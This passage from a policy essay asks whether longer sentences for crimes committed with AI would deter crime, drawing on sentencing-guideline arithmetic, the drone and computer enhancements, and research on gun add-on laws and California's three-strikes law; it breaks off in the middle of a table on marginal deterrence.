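There is much less evidence that AI helps offenders escape arrest. The FBI warns that AI-generated content is getting harder to detect, but it means that victims may not recognize a fake, not that investigators can't find the person who made it. AI can hide an identity in some crimes. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, possibly with deepfakes, and generally seem to want access to a company's network. But in an ordinary scam, a cloned voice doesn't hide the bank account that receives the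 money.

### What sentences already count

If the man who cloned a grandson's voice and took $4,000 from one grandmother did the same to 100 families, the loss would be $400,000. Under the 2025 guidelines, that loss adds 12 levels to the starting level of 7, and having ten or more victims adds another 2. At level 21, a first offender faces 37 to 46 months in prison, before any adjustment for vulnerable victims. The guidelines also count losses that an offender intended but failed to cause, so his unsuccessful calls can raise the sentence too.

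A mimic who stole the same $400,000 from 100 families using his own voice would also be at level 21. Adding two levels for AI would raise the range to 46 to 57 months for the man who used software and leave the mimic's unchanged, even though their victims suffered equally. If the reason for the extra levels is that AI creates more victims, the guidelines have already added 14 levels for those victims and their losses.

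This objection is weaker outside fraud. The FBI received 1,764 complaints of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking that involved AI, with total losses of only $2.9 million and $1.4 million respectively. A student whose classmates have seen a fake nude picture of her may lose no money. Financial loss is a poor measure of that harm, and a legislature might reasonably decide that existing sentences are too low. But it could raise them according to how many people saw the picture or how long the harassment lasted, which would also cover a forger who used older editing software.

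A more interesting argument for supporters is that AI helps offenders conceal their crimes. If AI reduced a fraudster's chance of prison from 10 to 8 percent, the sentence would have to rise by a quarter to keep the expected penalty the same, which is about what two offense levels add. But nobody has measured how much AI lowers the chance of conviction, if it does at all. If the chance fell from 10 to 1 percent, two levels would be far too small an increase. The fraud guideline also already increases sentences for especially complex concealment, so an AI enhancement could count that twice too.

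The claim about skill fits existing law worst. After Monaco's speech, the law firm Crowell & Moring suggested in *DOJ Announces Stiffer Penalties for Crimes Committed with the Use of AI* (2024) that prosecutors could seek the existing two-level increase for using a "special skill". The skill must be one that the general public lacks, and it usually takes substantial education, training or licensing. The increase might apply to an engineer who built his own voice-cloning system, but it fits poorly when someone used a chatbot because he lacked such a skill.

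Needing less skill also doesn't obviously make an offender more blameworthy. A novice who runs a scam with borrowed software has arguably put less effort into becoming a criminal than an expert who spent years practicing. When more people become able to commit a crime, society has good reason to protect victims better, or perhaps to raise the penalty for everyone who commits it, but that isn't a reason to punish people who used AI more harshly than people who did the same damage without it.

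### How far the gun comparison goes

A robbery at gunpoint can kill someone even if the robber only meant to frighten the cashier. When nobody dies, a sentence based only on the injuries and the money taken would miss that risk, so a gun enhancement accounts for it. Most AI-assisted frauds have no comparable hidden risk, and a court can count the victim's loss afterwards.

The comparison with guns works much better for some other uses of AI. A person who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, or to plan the release of a pathogen, may endanger lives even if the attack fails. Monaco had a wide range of crimes in mind, from election fraud to cyber warfare, according to Crowell & Moring. A loaded gun is dangerous in almost any robbery, but the danger AI adds depends on what the offender does with it.

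Victims also experience guns and AI differently. A robber shows the gun because it frightens people into obeying, while a cloned voice works only as long as the victim doesn't notice it is fake. In some cases, though, the fake itself causes the terror. In virtual kidnappings, criminals send families altered photos or videos as "proof of life" for a relative nobody has kidnapped. A rule that punished offenders for making victims fear for someone's life would cover those cases without mentioning AI.

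AI often has an innocent role in a crime, which is rarely true of guns. A tax cheat may use a chatbot to tidy up his letter to the tax office, and he may not even know that his accounting software uses AI.

Existing weapon rules also tend to distinguish degrees of use. For endangering an aircraft, for example, the guidelines add 5 levels for firing a gun, 4 for otherwise using a dangerous weapon and 3 for only brandishing one or threatening to use it. In its 2024 request, the Justice Department did not distinguish in this way between a burglar who asked a chatbot about rubbish collection and one who used AI to defeat an alarm system.

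### When the tool becomes ordinary

The closest precedent for an AI enhancement is probably the two-level increase for using a computer in crimes involving child sexual abuse images. In the Sex Crimes Against Children Prevention Act of 1995, Congress called for heavier punishment when offenders used computers. The court in *United States v. Roberts* listed four concerns behind that law, beginning with the wide and instantaneous spread of images by computer. Congress also worried that computers made these crimes harder to investigate. Supporters of an AI enhancement give nearly the same reasons.

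In 1995, using a computer may well have distinguished offenders who could spread images unusually widely, but by fiscal year 2019 the sentence increase for using one applied to nearly all offenders. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) covers 1,340 people sentenced that year for possessing, receiving or distributing such images. Courts applied the increase to 96.3 percent of the possession offenders, 95.4 percent of the distributors and 93.8 percent of those who received images without intending to distribute them.

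Increases for the victims' age, for especially cruel images or images of very young children, and for the number of images had become nearly as routine. Together with the computer increase, they typically added 13 levels. A first offender convicted of possession therefore goes from level 18 to level 31, and a guilty plea usually brings him down to 28, where the sentencing range is 78 to 97 months. Without the computer increase, the range would be 63 to 78 months. The typical offender faces 15 to 19 more months for using a computer, which nearly all offenders did.

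Judges largely stopped following this guideline. They sentenced 73.3 percent of these offenders within the recommended range in fiscal year 2005, but only 30.0 percent in 2019. Over the same period, the guideline's average recommended minimum rose from 98 to 136 months, while the average sentence rose only from 91 to 103 months. The computer increase was only part of the cause, since it accounts for just two of the 13 levels. Judges were also freer to depart from the guidelines after the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Still, the Commission concluded that increases meant for the worst offenders no longer distinguished them from other offenders.

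The judge in *Roberts* found it hard to see why ordinary possession on a computer deserved two more levels, writing that "This is not the 1980s or even 1990s", but accepted that a computer could justify more punishment when it made distribution easier. This sensible distinction concerns what the offender did with the computer.

In a 2012 report to Congress, the Commission had similarly recommended basing these sentences mainly on the content of an offender's collection, his involvement with other offenders, and any sexual abuse or exploitation beyond the images. Judges were evidently doing some of this already. In 2019, sentences averaged 71 months for offenders who had neither taken part in an online community nor engaged in abusive conduct, 79 months for those who had taken part in an online community, and 134 months for those who had also engaged in abusive conduct.

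But the Commission could not remove the computer increase, because Congress had ordered it. In its 2012 report, the Commission asked Congress for permission to update the rule, and nine years later Congress still had not acted. Legislators who order an AI enhancement could create the same problem, probably sooner, because AI has spread so fast.

If there is no longer any practical way to commit a crime without AI, a longer sentence for using it applies to everyone who commits that crime. The added time might still deter a few people, but it gives offenders no incentive to choose a less harmful method. It works like an ordinary increase in the penalty, except that the prosecution must also prove that the offender used AI.

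Virginia's law on encryption has aged in much the same way. In 1999 the state made willfully using encryption to further a crime a separate misdemeanor, punishable by up to 12 months in jail. At the time, most people had to take deliberate steps to encrypt a message. Popular messaging apps now do it automatically, so two burglars who arrange to meet over WhatsApp have used encryption even if they never thought about it. The word "willfully" may protect them, but a court would have to decide what they intended by leaving a default setting unchanged.

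### The new penalty for drones

Congress has nonetheless taken the same approach to drones. The SAFER SKIES Act raises the maximum sentence for a felony if the offender knowingly operated a drone during the crime or to further it. The maximum doubles or rises by five years, whichever adds less. The Act also ordered the Sentencing Commission to add at least six offense levels in those cases and at least four in all other cases involving a drone.

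The U.S. Sentencing Commission adopted the minimum figures on August 27, 2026, in a guideline that will take effect on March 15, 2027, unless Congress intervenes. The Commission's *Amendment to the Sentencing Guidelines (Preliminary)* (2026) does not count merely possessing a drone as using one. If the same drone use is also the only basis for another increase, the judge applies whichever provision produces the higher level instead of adding both.

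These are large increases. A first offender who smuggles a mobile phone into a prison starts at level 6, with a range of 0 to 6 months. Flying it in by drone would mean at least level 10, or 6 to 12 months. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Comment on the Proposed Unmanned Aircraft Amendment* (2026), federal public defenders noted that using a dangerous weapon in a robbery also adds four levels.

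Judges also did not seem to think that existing sentences for crimes involving drones were too low. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendment on Unmanned Aircraft* (2026) identified 113 drone cases in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, about 0.1 percent of all cases. Offenders mostly used the drones to deliver contraband to prisons (47 percent) or to watch border crossings (35 percent). Judges went above the guideline range in only 2 percent of the drone cases. In drug-trafficking cases with a drone, the average sentence was 79 months, below the average guideline minimum of 97 months.

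The Justice Department reasonably argued that using a drone can add harm that other rules miss. The guidelines already punish distributing drugs inside a prison, but a drone also gets past the guards and scanners. The Department saw little risk that courts would overuse the increase, because drone cases were rare. Rarity would not limit an AI enhancement in the same way. The Department also conceded that using a drone may not necessarily be sophisticated once drones become more common, but the four-level minimum increase will remain until Congress changes it.

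The defenders also asked the Commission to limit the four-level increase to people who knew that a drone was involved. In 42 percent of the cases, the sentenced person had not personally used one. The Commission did not add the knowledge requirement. The penalty for using a drone can hardly deter a smuggler who does not know that his partner plans to use one, and the same would be true of a money courier who does not know that a scam's organizers cloned voices.

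The rule against double counting looks like a good model for AI, but it would solve only part of the problem. It could stop a judge from adding levels for both AI and sophisticated means because of the same cloned voice. An increase for AI would still overlap with the increases for loss and victims, since those depend on how much money the offender took and from how many people, whatever tool he used.

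### A narrower rule, or a symbolic one

Supporters can reply that these examples are a reason to draft an enhancement carefully, not to abandon the idea. It could apply only when AI made the crime more harmful or harder to detect, as Italy's broadly does. A legislature could also make it expire after, say, five years unless courts were still applying it to only a minority of cases. The Sentencing Commission already tracks how often courts use each increase, so it could check this.

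This would avoid punishing someone more harshly because a chatbot corrected their spelling, but a court would have to imagine the crime without AI to decide whether AI made it worse. Scammers pretended to be grandsons in trouble long before they could clone voices, and some grandmothers believed them. If a grandmother sends $4,000 after hearing a cloned voice, in many cases nobody will know whether she would have sent it anyway.

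A narrow rule, such as Italy's, also makes the extra penalty harder to predict. The features that make an AI sentencing enhancement fairer therefore tend to make it a weaker deterrent.

Some supporters may favor longer sentences even without a deterrent effect, because deterrence is only one purpose of punishment. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment also expresses a community's condemnation. On this view, lawmakers could use a longer sentence to tell the public that imitating a terrified grandchild is a special kind of cruelty, beyond the theft, even if no scammer had heard of the law.

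I think many people would agree about the cruelty, but the talented mimic is just as cruel, and a tax cheat who used AI to format a spreadsheet is not. If the legislature wants to condemn people who exploit a family's fear, it can raise the penalty for doing that, with or without AI. A general penalty for using AI would convey less condemnation as AI became ordinary, just as we now learn almost nothing about an offender from the two extra levels for using a computer.

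## Do laws that add prison time for guns reduce gun crime?

Extra prison time for using a gun may slightly reduce gun robberies, but the evidence is mixed. One national study estimated that they fell by about 5 percent within three years, while another found little effect in most states. A study of court cases in Detroit found that judges cancelled much of the extra time by shortening the rest of the sentence.

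### Detroit's two-year add-on

Since January 1, 1977, having a gun while committing a felony in Michigan has generally added two years in prison to the sentence for the felony. The National Rifle Association and the United Auto Workers both supported the law, which passed the state House 100 to 5. *Mandatory Sentencing and Firearms Violence* (Loftin, Heumann and McDowall, 1983) studied the law's first two years in Detroit.

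Conditions there were unusually good for deterrence. The county prosecutor helped organize a publicity campaign, with billboards and bumper stickers that read "One With a Gun Gets You Two". He told his staff to charge the gun offence whenever the facts supported it and forbade them to drop it in plea bargains. Heumann and Loftin had examined this policy earlier in *Mandatory Sentencing and the Abolition of Plea Bargaining*.

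Loftin and colleagues analyzed about 7,350 cases from 1976 to 1978, covering six violent crimes. For each crime, they compared the change in sentences for gun cases with the change for cases without a gun. A drive to clear the court's backlog, for instance, would presumably change sentences equally in both groups and so not affect the comparison. They measured sentences as the time until a defendant's earliest possible release, counting it as zero for anyone who avoided prison, including defendants who were acquitted or had their cases dismissed.

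| Original charge | Added time for those sent to prison | Expected time for everyone charged |
|---|---|---|
| Felonious assault | 266 days | Rose |
| Assault with intent to do great bodily harm | 563 days | No clear change |
| Assault with intent to murder | 662 days | Rose |
| Armed robbery | 388 days | No clear change |
| First-degree sexual assault | No clear change | No clear change |
| Murder | No clear change | No clear change |

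Armed robbers who went to prison received little more than half of the advertised two-year (730-day) increase. The researchers counted any term over ten years as ten, which may hide some increases for murder.

In interviews, judges and lawyers described how shorter sentences for the underlying crime offset the rest of the added time. People who worked in the court shared a sense of the "going rate" for a typical crime. One prosecutor said that a robbery that used to bring seven and a half to fifteen years now brought five and a half to fifteen, plus two for the gun. A judge said that a robber who deserved five years would still get five, as "two plus three".

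This arithmetic does not work when the usual sentence is below two years. Felonious assault, which means threatening or attacking somebody with a weapon without intending to kill or cause great bodily harm, often brought no prison time at all. Defence lawyers in these cases often asked for a trial without a jury. The judge could then doubt that the gun had worked, or convict the defendant of a misdemeanor, which eliminated the gun charge. Lawyers called these "wired trials" when they had settled the outcome with the judge beforehand. Conviction rates for felonious assault with a gun fell, mainly because judges dismissed more cases, but those who were convicted became more likely to go to prison. As a result, one person could get two years in prison while another who had done much the same thing got none.

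The criminologist Michael Tonry later made a similar criticism of mandatory enhancements in general. According to The Marshall Project's *Politicians Still Say Longer Prison Sentences Prevent Gun Violence But Do They* (2015), he wrote that judges often reduce the sentence for the underlying crime when they have to add years for a gun.

Loftin and colleagues allowed for trends and seasons and found a significant drop only in gun homicides, of nearly eleven a month. Crime in Detroit was about 18 percent lower in 1977 than in 1976, and early in 1977 the city went six days without a murder for the first time in ten years. But violent crime had peaked in July 1976, five months before the law took effect and four months before the publicity campaign, and unarmed robberies fell along with gun robberies.

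They doubted that the law had caused even this drop. If fewer people were pulling guns on each other, gun assaults should have fallen too, but they didn't. The law should also have prevented more killings of strangers, which are more often planned, than killings of friends and relatives, but both types fell by similar amounts.

The judges' sentencing probably doesn't explain the law's failure, because potential offenders had seen the billboards but not the court statistics. If the campaign had frightened them, gun crime should have dropped early in 1977 and recovered as word spread that sentences had hardly changed. The researchers saw no such pattern. They thought it more likely that two extra years made little difference to people who already risked much longer sentences, especially in a city where robbers had to expect that some victims would be armed.

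### More cities, more states

Detroit laid off nearly a thousand police officers and replaced its police chief at about the time the law took effect, so its crime figures could have changed for reasons other than the law. *Comparative Study of the Preventive Effects of Mandatory Sentencing Laws* (McDowall, Loftin and Wiersema, 1992) reduced this problem by pooling results from six cities: Detroit, Jacksonville, Miami, Tampa, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. An unrelated local event is unlikely to coincide with a new gun law in every city.

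Across the six cities, gun homicides fell after the laws took effect, while other homicides changed little. This led two of the Detroit researchers to view such laws more favorably than they had nine years earlier. But gun assaults and gun robberies did not fall consistently. The researchers suggested that police figures for these crimes might be too unreliable to reveal an effect. They may be right, since people report nearly all homicides but not all assaults. It is still odd that the effect appeared for homicide rather than robbery, since offenders are more likely to plan robberies. The cities are in only three states, so the study tested only three laws.

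Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody studied nearly every state. Their conference paper, *Impacts of Enhanced Penalties for Crimes with Deadly Weapons* (1992), counted 47 states with laws that increased penalties for crimes involving deadly weapons. It compared each state with the others and found a slight tendency towards longer prison stays, fewer murders and fewer property crimes. But the published article, *Impact of Enhanced Prison Terms for Felonies Committed With Guns* (1995), used 16 to 24 years of data and concluded that the laws had reduced gun crime in no more than a few states. It found little evidence that they generally reduced crime or increased prison populations.

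If courts everywhere had imposed the extra years in full, prison populations should eventually have grown, unless the laws deterred enough crime to compensate. The lack of growth suggests that courts elsewhere may have offset the add-ons as Detroit's did. But Marvell and Moody pointed out that deterrence depends on what offenders believe about a law, so a law could deter people for a while even if judges undermined it.

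They also warned that gun laws can change how crimes are reported and recorded, as well as how many are committed. Publicity about a law may make victims more willing to report an armed robbery, or make police officers more likely to record a weapon, and either would hide a real decline in gun crime. Officers who dislike the mandatory sentence may instead leave the gun out of their reports, which would make gun crime appear to fall even if it hadn't.

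### The best evidence for deterrence

The strongest national evidence for gun add-ons comes from *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration using Sentencing Enhancements* (Abrams, 2012). Thirty states had adopted add-on laws by 1996. The extra prison time starts only when the original sentence would have ended, so a fall in gun robberies before then points to deterrence. Many prisoners leave before their full term ends, so Abrams looked only at the first three years after each law took effect.

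States passed their laws in different years, which allowed him to compare states that had just adopted an add-on with states that had not. In simplified form, he estimated

log(gun robberies per person) = β × L + state effect + year effect + other factors

L is 1 during the first three years of an add-on law and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Florida and Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national changes in crime. The other factors include poverty, unemployment, police numbers and the prison population. When β is small, it is roughly the proportional change in gun robberies that accompanied the law.

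Abrams used reports from 521 police agencies between 1965 and 2002, covering about 40 percent of the US population. In his preferred version, which also gives each state its own crime trend, β is −0.05, a fall of about 5 percent. Other versions give falls of up to 18 percent. He found no significant change in the first year alone. To see how often chance would produce similar results, he assigned fictitious starting dates to the states 500 times. Several of his estimates remained significant.

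Still, the laws may not have caused the drop in gun robberies. In the version of the analysis with separate state trends, gun robberies were highest two years before the laws took effect and had already begun to fall by the time they did. Legislators may pass gun laws when robbery is unusually common, and an unusually high crime rate often falls without any new law. Abrams suggests that offenders may have heard about the laws while legislators were still debating them. The largest drops came in the first two years after the laws passed, which is consistent with both explanations.

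If the laws deterred people, longer add-ons should also have reduced robbery more than shorter ones. Abrams found no significant evidence of this, perhaps because many states allowed a range of add-ons and he had to choose one length for each state. His 5 percent estimate is also not statistically significant when he uses statewide data or gives all police agencies equal weight, although it does not get smaller in either case.

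Marvell and Moody had reached a more negative conclusion from largely the same laws. Abrams notes that they counted every year after a law passed, so they measured deterrence together with the effect of keeping offenders in prison longer. But longer confinement should have made the laws look more effective in later years, so this does not fully explain the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that a 5 percent change is hard to detect in crime data that vary so much from state to state and year to year.

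The two most favorable studies also disagree about which crimes fell. McDowall and colleagues found that the laws reduced gun homicides but found no consistent effect on robberies, while Abrams found that they reduced robberies. Abrams told The Marshall Project that add-ons do little about homicide, partly because homicide sentences are already much longer than the typical add-on.

Abrams estimates an elasticity of about −0.10. At that elasticity, a two-level increase in the federal guidelines would prevent about 2.5 percent of offences. This is within the limit from Lee and McCrary's Florida study and far below what the Italian pardon study would imply. If courts imposed only part of the add-ons, as they did in Detroit, offenders may have responded more strongly to each month of actual prison than Abrams estimates.

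### Did robbers switch weapons?

Robbers might respond to a gun law by carrying knives instead. If so, robberies without guns should rise after the law takes effect. Abrams checked for this and also looked at burglary, in case robbers had switched to a different crime.

| Crime | Change within three years of the law | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun robbery | −5% | Yes |
| Robbery without a gun | −3% | No |
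| Burglary | −5% | Yes |
| Gun assault | −1% | No |

None of these crimes increased. In Detroit, the share of robberies that were armed and the share of assaults that involved a gun did not change significantly. Robbers therefore do not seem to have switched weapons in large numbers, though in Detroit this may be because the law did not discourage them from using guns.

Abrams thinks some people gave up crime altogether because a criminal career had become less attractive. This could explain part of the fall in burglary, since some burglars carry guns for protection and many add-on laws apply even if the offender never shows the gun. But burglary fell as much as gun robbery, which would also happen if the states that passed gun laws were getting tougher on crime in other ways. Abrams acknowledges this possibility.

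Loftin and colleagues had used crimes without guns as a comparison group to detect such general changes. If we do the same with Abrams's figures, we subtract the 3 percent fall in other robberies from the 5 percent fall in gun robberies, which leaves 2 percentage points. That estimate is closer to the truth if other policies explain the fall in other robberies, but it is too low if gun laws discourage robbery of every kind, because the subtraction then removes part of their effect. We cannot determine which explanation is correct from crime figures alone.

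Marvell and Moody warned that a gun law could increase the total number of crimes even if it reduced the number of guns used. A robber without a gun may have to choose poorer or weaker victims, and may then commit more robberies to make the same money. Abrams's estimates show no sign of this, as total robberies did not rise.

### The dispute over Proposition 8

In June 1982, California voters approved Proposition 8, which added five years to a serious felony sentence for each earlier serious felony conviction. The law covered assault with a gun, but also murder, rape, robbery and burglary of a home, so it was not mainly a gun law. Kessler and Levitt (1999) estimated that covered crimes fell by 4 percent in the first year and 8 percent after three years. They attributed these early effects to deterrence, for the same reason as Abrams. According to *Sentence Enhancements Reduce Crime*, a summary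 from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the fall reached 20 percent after seven years. By then, the law was keeping some offenders in prison who would otherwise have been free.

Kessler and Levitt compared the change in crimes covered by Proposition 8 with the change in similar crimes it did not cover, such as burglary of a shop. They then compared the gap in California with the gap in the rest of the country. Suppose covered crimes fell by 10 percent in California and uncovered ones by 3 percent, a gap of 7 points. If covered crimes fell by 3 points more than uncovered ones in the rest of the country, the estimated effect of the law is a 4-point reduction.

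Kessler and Levitt's 1998 working paper, *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, reported that crimes covered by the longer sentences fell by more than 10 percent in the first year and 20 to 40 percent after three years, compared with similar crimes that were not covered. The published figures are far lower, so the size of the estimated effect evidently depends on how researchers make the comparison.

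*Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California* (Webster, Doob and Zimring, 2006) challenged Kessler and Levitt's study, which had used crime figures from every other year. When Webster and colleagues added the missing years, they found that crime in California had begun to fall before Proposition 8 and did not fall faster afterwards. They concluded that the fuller data gave no evidence of deterrence.

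Levitt replied that the critics had misunderstood his method. It required only that covered crimes fall by more than the comparison crimes, not that crime in California start falling in 1982. Abrams also thinks that some of the criticism came from misunderstanding the method.

This is a good answer to the objection that crime was falling in general, but it does not rule out that covered crimes were already falling faster than the comparison crimes before voters approved the law. To check, researchers need to know when the gap between the two groups opened, which data from alternate years don't show well. Even with complete data, the evidence would come from one law in one state, so another change in California in the early 1980s could have affected the same crimes.

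Another problem with the comparison crimes works in Levitt's favor. Kessler and Piehl found that after Proposition 8, Californian courts gave longer sentences both for covered crimes and for legally similar crimes that the law did not cover, which they attributed to prosecutors seeking the longest sentences they could get. If potential offenders noticed, the law may have discouraged some of the comparison crimes too, which would make the estimates too low.

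Proposition 8 was better suited to deterring crime than Michigan's law because its extra years actually led to longer sentences and it applied to people who already had a serious conviction. Like the released prisoners in Italy, these people had a personal reason to know what punishment another conviction would bring.

### Florida and Richmond

Florida's 10-20-Life law of 1999 set minimum sentences of 10 years for having a gun during certain felonies, 20 years for firing it, and 25 years to life for seriously injuring or killing someone with it. Gun crime fell afterward, and state officials credited the law. Without a comparison group, though, the decline is very weak evidence that the law worked, because crime had already been falling for years in Florida and most of the country.

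The law also caused some of the problems that Detroit's judges had tried to avoid. Some people received 20 years in prison for firing a warning shot, and in 2016 the legislature removed aggravated assault from the crimes the law covered.

In 1997, federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began a program called Project Exile. They prosecuted people in federal court for gun crimes that state courts would normally have handled, especially gun possession by convicted felons. Federal sentences were usually longer, and the prosecutors advertised the penalties heavily. Gun homicides dropped sharply in 1998, and the program became a national model. The Bush administration later proposed $550 million over two years for a broader effort with the same aim.

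Raphael and Ludwig (2003) compared Richmond with other cities and concluded that nearly all of the drop in gun homicides would probably have happened without Project Exile. Gun homicides in Richmond had risen unusually fast in the preceding years, and the cities with the largest rises tended to have the largest falls afterwards. However, a 2005 study of large cities by Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues found that gun homicides fell faster in Richmond than elsewhere. Even a clear success would not show that longer sentences were responsible, because Project Exile may also have increased the chance that someone caught with a gun would go to prison at all.

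Bluhm Legal Clinic's *Gun Violence Memo*, in which a group of law professors argued against mandatory sentences, cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that also found little support for gun policies based on deterrence. The memo is advocacy, and those policies include more than added prison time, but Marvell and Moody's results are similar. Michigan's law has nevertheless lasted for decades. The reform group Safe & Just Michigan was still campaigning to end the mandatory two years for a first offence in *The Problems of Mandatory Sentencing* (2020).

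### What carries over to AI

Judges would probably offset added prison time for AI by shortening the sentence for the underlying crime, as Detroit judges did with guns. A judge who thinks a voice-cloning scam deserves three years can give one year for the fraud and two for the AI. Detroit's strict ban on plea bargaining did not prevent this, and federal judges have more freedom because the sentencing guidelines are advisory.

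The form of the law also matters. Abrams found no significant effect from laws that only set a minimum sentence for gun crimes rather than adding time. Georgia's SB 9 would have mainly set a minimum, of at least two years for most listed felonies. The comparison is imperfect because armed robbers usually faced more than the gun minimum anyway, while many small-time fraudsters would get less than two years without SB 9. Georgia's minimum would therefore change more sentences than the gun minimums did, and judges could not offset it by reducing the rest of the sentence. They might acquit more people instead, as judges did in Detroit.

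Other conditions that helped gun laws are much weaker for AI. A robber normally shows the gun to the victim, who can describe it to the police, and officers often find it when they arrest him. He therefore has good reason to expect the extra charge if he is caught. A victim of a cloned voice may never know that it was fake, and officers who arrest a scammer usually won't find the software on him. The chance that a prosecutor will charge and prove the extra fact, which is part of the earlier formula, is therefore likely to be lower for AI than for a gun.

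A robber is also in the same city as the cashier, under the same law, so a billboard on the way to the shop can reach him and his friends. Someone who phones victims in Michigan from another country will not see the billboard and may have little fear of a Michigan court. Publicity aimed at these callers would have to appear where they buy their tools or discuss their methods.

Gun laws are also easier to explain. An offender can learn both what to avoid and what the penalty is from the slogan "One With a Gun Gets You Two." The Sentencing Commission's proposed test of whether an offender had used an emerging technology in ways that everyday users do not would be hard to reduce to a slogan. Legislators could make an AI law just as simple by punishing any use of AI in a crime, but then it would also cover trivial uses.

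It would also be harder to find out whether an AI law deterred misuse. Abrams could separate deterrence from confinement because gun robbers were already going to prison for several years. Many first-time fraudsters now get little or no prison time. If a new law sent them to prison for two years, confinement would immediately prevent some fraud, so a fall in AI fraud the following year could be due to either deterrence or confinement.

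## What did three-strikes laws do to crime?

Under California's 1994 three-strikes law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life in prison for another felony. The threat may have discouraged some of them from reoffending, but most studies find that the law did little to reduce crime statewide. Some researchers argue that three-strikes laws increased violence, because they removed the extra penalty for committing the worse of two crimes. The evidence for this is weak, but laws that would punish every use of AI alike share the flaw of not penalizing worse crimes more heavily.

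### What a strike cost

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 US states passed three-strikes laws. California's was the harshest and most widely used, according to *Three Strikes in California* (Bird, Gill and colleagues, 2022). A strike is an earlier conviction for a felony that state law classes as serious or violent, such as robbery, rape or burglary of a home. Someone with one strike gets double the usual sentence for any new felony. Under the original law, someone with two strikes got at least 25 years to life for any new felony, so a man with two old burglary convictions could get a life sentence for theft. In 2005, 46 percent of the people serving third-strike sentences were in prison for a felony that was neither serious nor violent.

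Voters narrowed the law in 2012. A new felony now normally brings 25 years to life only if it is also serious or violent, and a lesser felony brings a doubled sentence. Most research on the law's effects concerns the original version.

In 1994 a team led by Peter Greenwood predicted that California's three-strikes law, if fully applied, would cut serious crime by 28 percent through confinement alone, at a cost of $5.5 billion a year. The team also expected the state's prison population to more than double within about five years. It grew by only 38 percent between 1993 and 1998, partly because prosecutors could disregard earlier strikes.

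### Two strikes against one

Crime fell in California after 1994, but it also fell in states without a three-strikes law. A convincing test therefore has to compare people who lived through the same decline and differed only in the punishment they faced.

Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people released from Californian prisons who had twice been tried for a strikeable offence. Some had two strikeable convictions and so faced 25 years to life for another felony. Others had been convicted of a lesser offence in one of the two cases, so they had only one strike. The result of a trial depends partly on luck, such as whether there is a good eyewitness or a lenient judge, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Felony arrests were 17 to 20 percent lower among people with two strikes. Confinement can't explain the gap, because the researchers tracked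 both groups after their release.

The researchers also ran the comparison in other states. In Illinois and New York, which had no comparable law, people with the equivalent of two strikes were arrested about as often as those with one. In Texas, which had such a law, people with two were arrested less often than those with one.

Still, the Californian groups differed in small ways. People with two strikes had an average of 7.6 earlier arrests, compared with 8.5 for those with one, and had been slightly older at their first arrest. Chance is unlikely to explain all of these differences, and they suggest that the two-strike group may have been a little less prone to crime from the start.

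A later re-analysis of the same data raised a bigger doubt by finding that drug arrests were 31 percent lower among people with two strikes, but arrests for the main violent and property crimes were only 0.3 percent lower. The second figure is imprecise, so the law could still have had a worthwhile effect on robbery or burglary. But if it mainly stopped people from selling drugs, other dealers probably took over their customers, and the public gained little.

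Even at face value, this deterrence was expensive, at about $148,000 per crime avoided by Helland and Tabarrok's estimate. They assumed that a third strike raised the typical sentence roughly fourfold, from 64 months to 22 years. The resulting elasticity is about −0.12, close to Abrams's estimate for gun laws.

California could probably have prevented more crime by spending its money for third-strike sentences on police instead. In 2010 it spent roughly $300 million on the extra years that third-strike prisoners were serving. If crime responds to police spending as strongly as research typically suggests, the same sum would have prevented about 19,000 crimes a year, or one for every $16,000. In a review of deterrence research, Durlauf and Nagin similarly concluded that long mandatory sentences such as California's are hard to justify as a way of deterring crime.

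### Crime across the state

If fear of a third strike was reducing crime, people with strikes should have made up a shrinking share of those arrested. Zimring, Kamin and Hawkins (1999), in *Crime and Punishment in California*, examined arrests in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco before and after California's three-strikes law took effect. In their later book on the same law, they reported that the decline in crime was spread evenly between people with and without strikes. They estimated that the law had reduced felonies by 0 to 2 percent in the short term.

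This is compatible with what Helland and Tabarrok found. A law can deter the people it targets and still barely change the crime rate, because other people commit most crimes. If people with two strikes committed 5 percent of all felonies, for example, a 20 percent fall in their offending would reduce total felonies by only 1 percent.

Three-strikes laws might also deter people with no record from crimes that would earn them a first strike, an effect that comparing people with and without strikes would miss. Joanna Shepherd tested this in 2002 with data from California's 58 counties. She estimated that strike sentences had prevented about 144,000 burglaries and 12,000 robberies in two years, and found no reduction in felonies that don't count as strikes. This is by far the most favorable result for the law. But Males and Macallair had compared the state's 12 largest counties in 1999 and found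 that crime had not fallen faster where prosecutors used the law more. Violent crime rose in Santa Clara, one of the counties that used the law most.

Bird and colleagues reviewed this research and sided with the skeptics. They argued that early studies reporting large effects had ignored national crime trends, among other flaws. They concluded that more recent work suggests, at most, a modest deterrent effect on less serious crimes. Over two decades, crime in California followed much the same path as in states that never passed a three-strikes law.

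National studies found no benefit either. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2004), in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, used data from 1980 to 2000 on 188 large cities, 110 in states with three-strikes laws and 78 as a comparison group. They found no significant drop in any of seven types of crime, whether immediate, from deterrence, or gradual, from longer confinement.

On a simple graph, crime fell slightly faster in the cities with three-strikes laws. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for rising prison populations, probably because the states that passed these laws were already imprisoning more people. This adjustment could hide part of a law's effect if the law was filling the prisons, but most of the states hardly used theirs. By mid-1998, 17 states had each sentenced fewer than 40 people under their laws, while California had sentenced more than 40,000,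 mostly to doubled terms. An average across all these states is therefore weak evidence of what a law like California's can do when courts apply it.

### A sheep or a lamb

When a worse crime brings a longer sentence, an offender has a reason to stop at the lesser one. Economists call this incentive marginal deterrence. Without it, according to an old proverb, a thief who would hang for stealing a lamb may as well steal a sheep.

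Suppose a burglary normally brings four years in prison and a robbery seven. These invented figures illustrate how different kinds of enhancement change the gap between the two prison terms.

| Rule | Burglary | Robbery | Extra penalty for robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 4 years | 7 years | 3 years |
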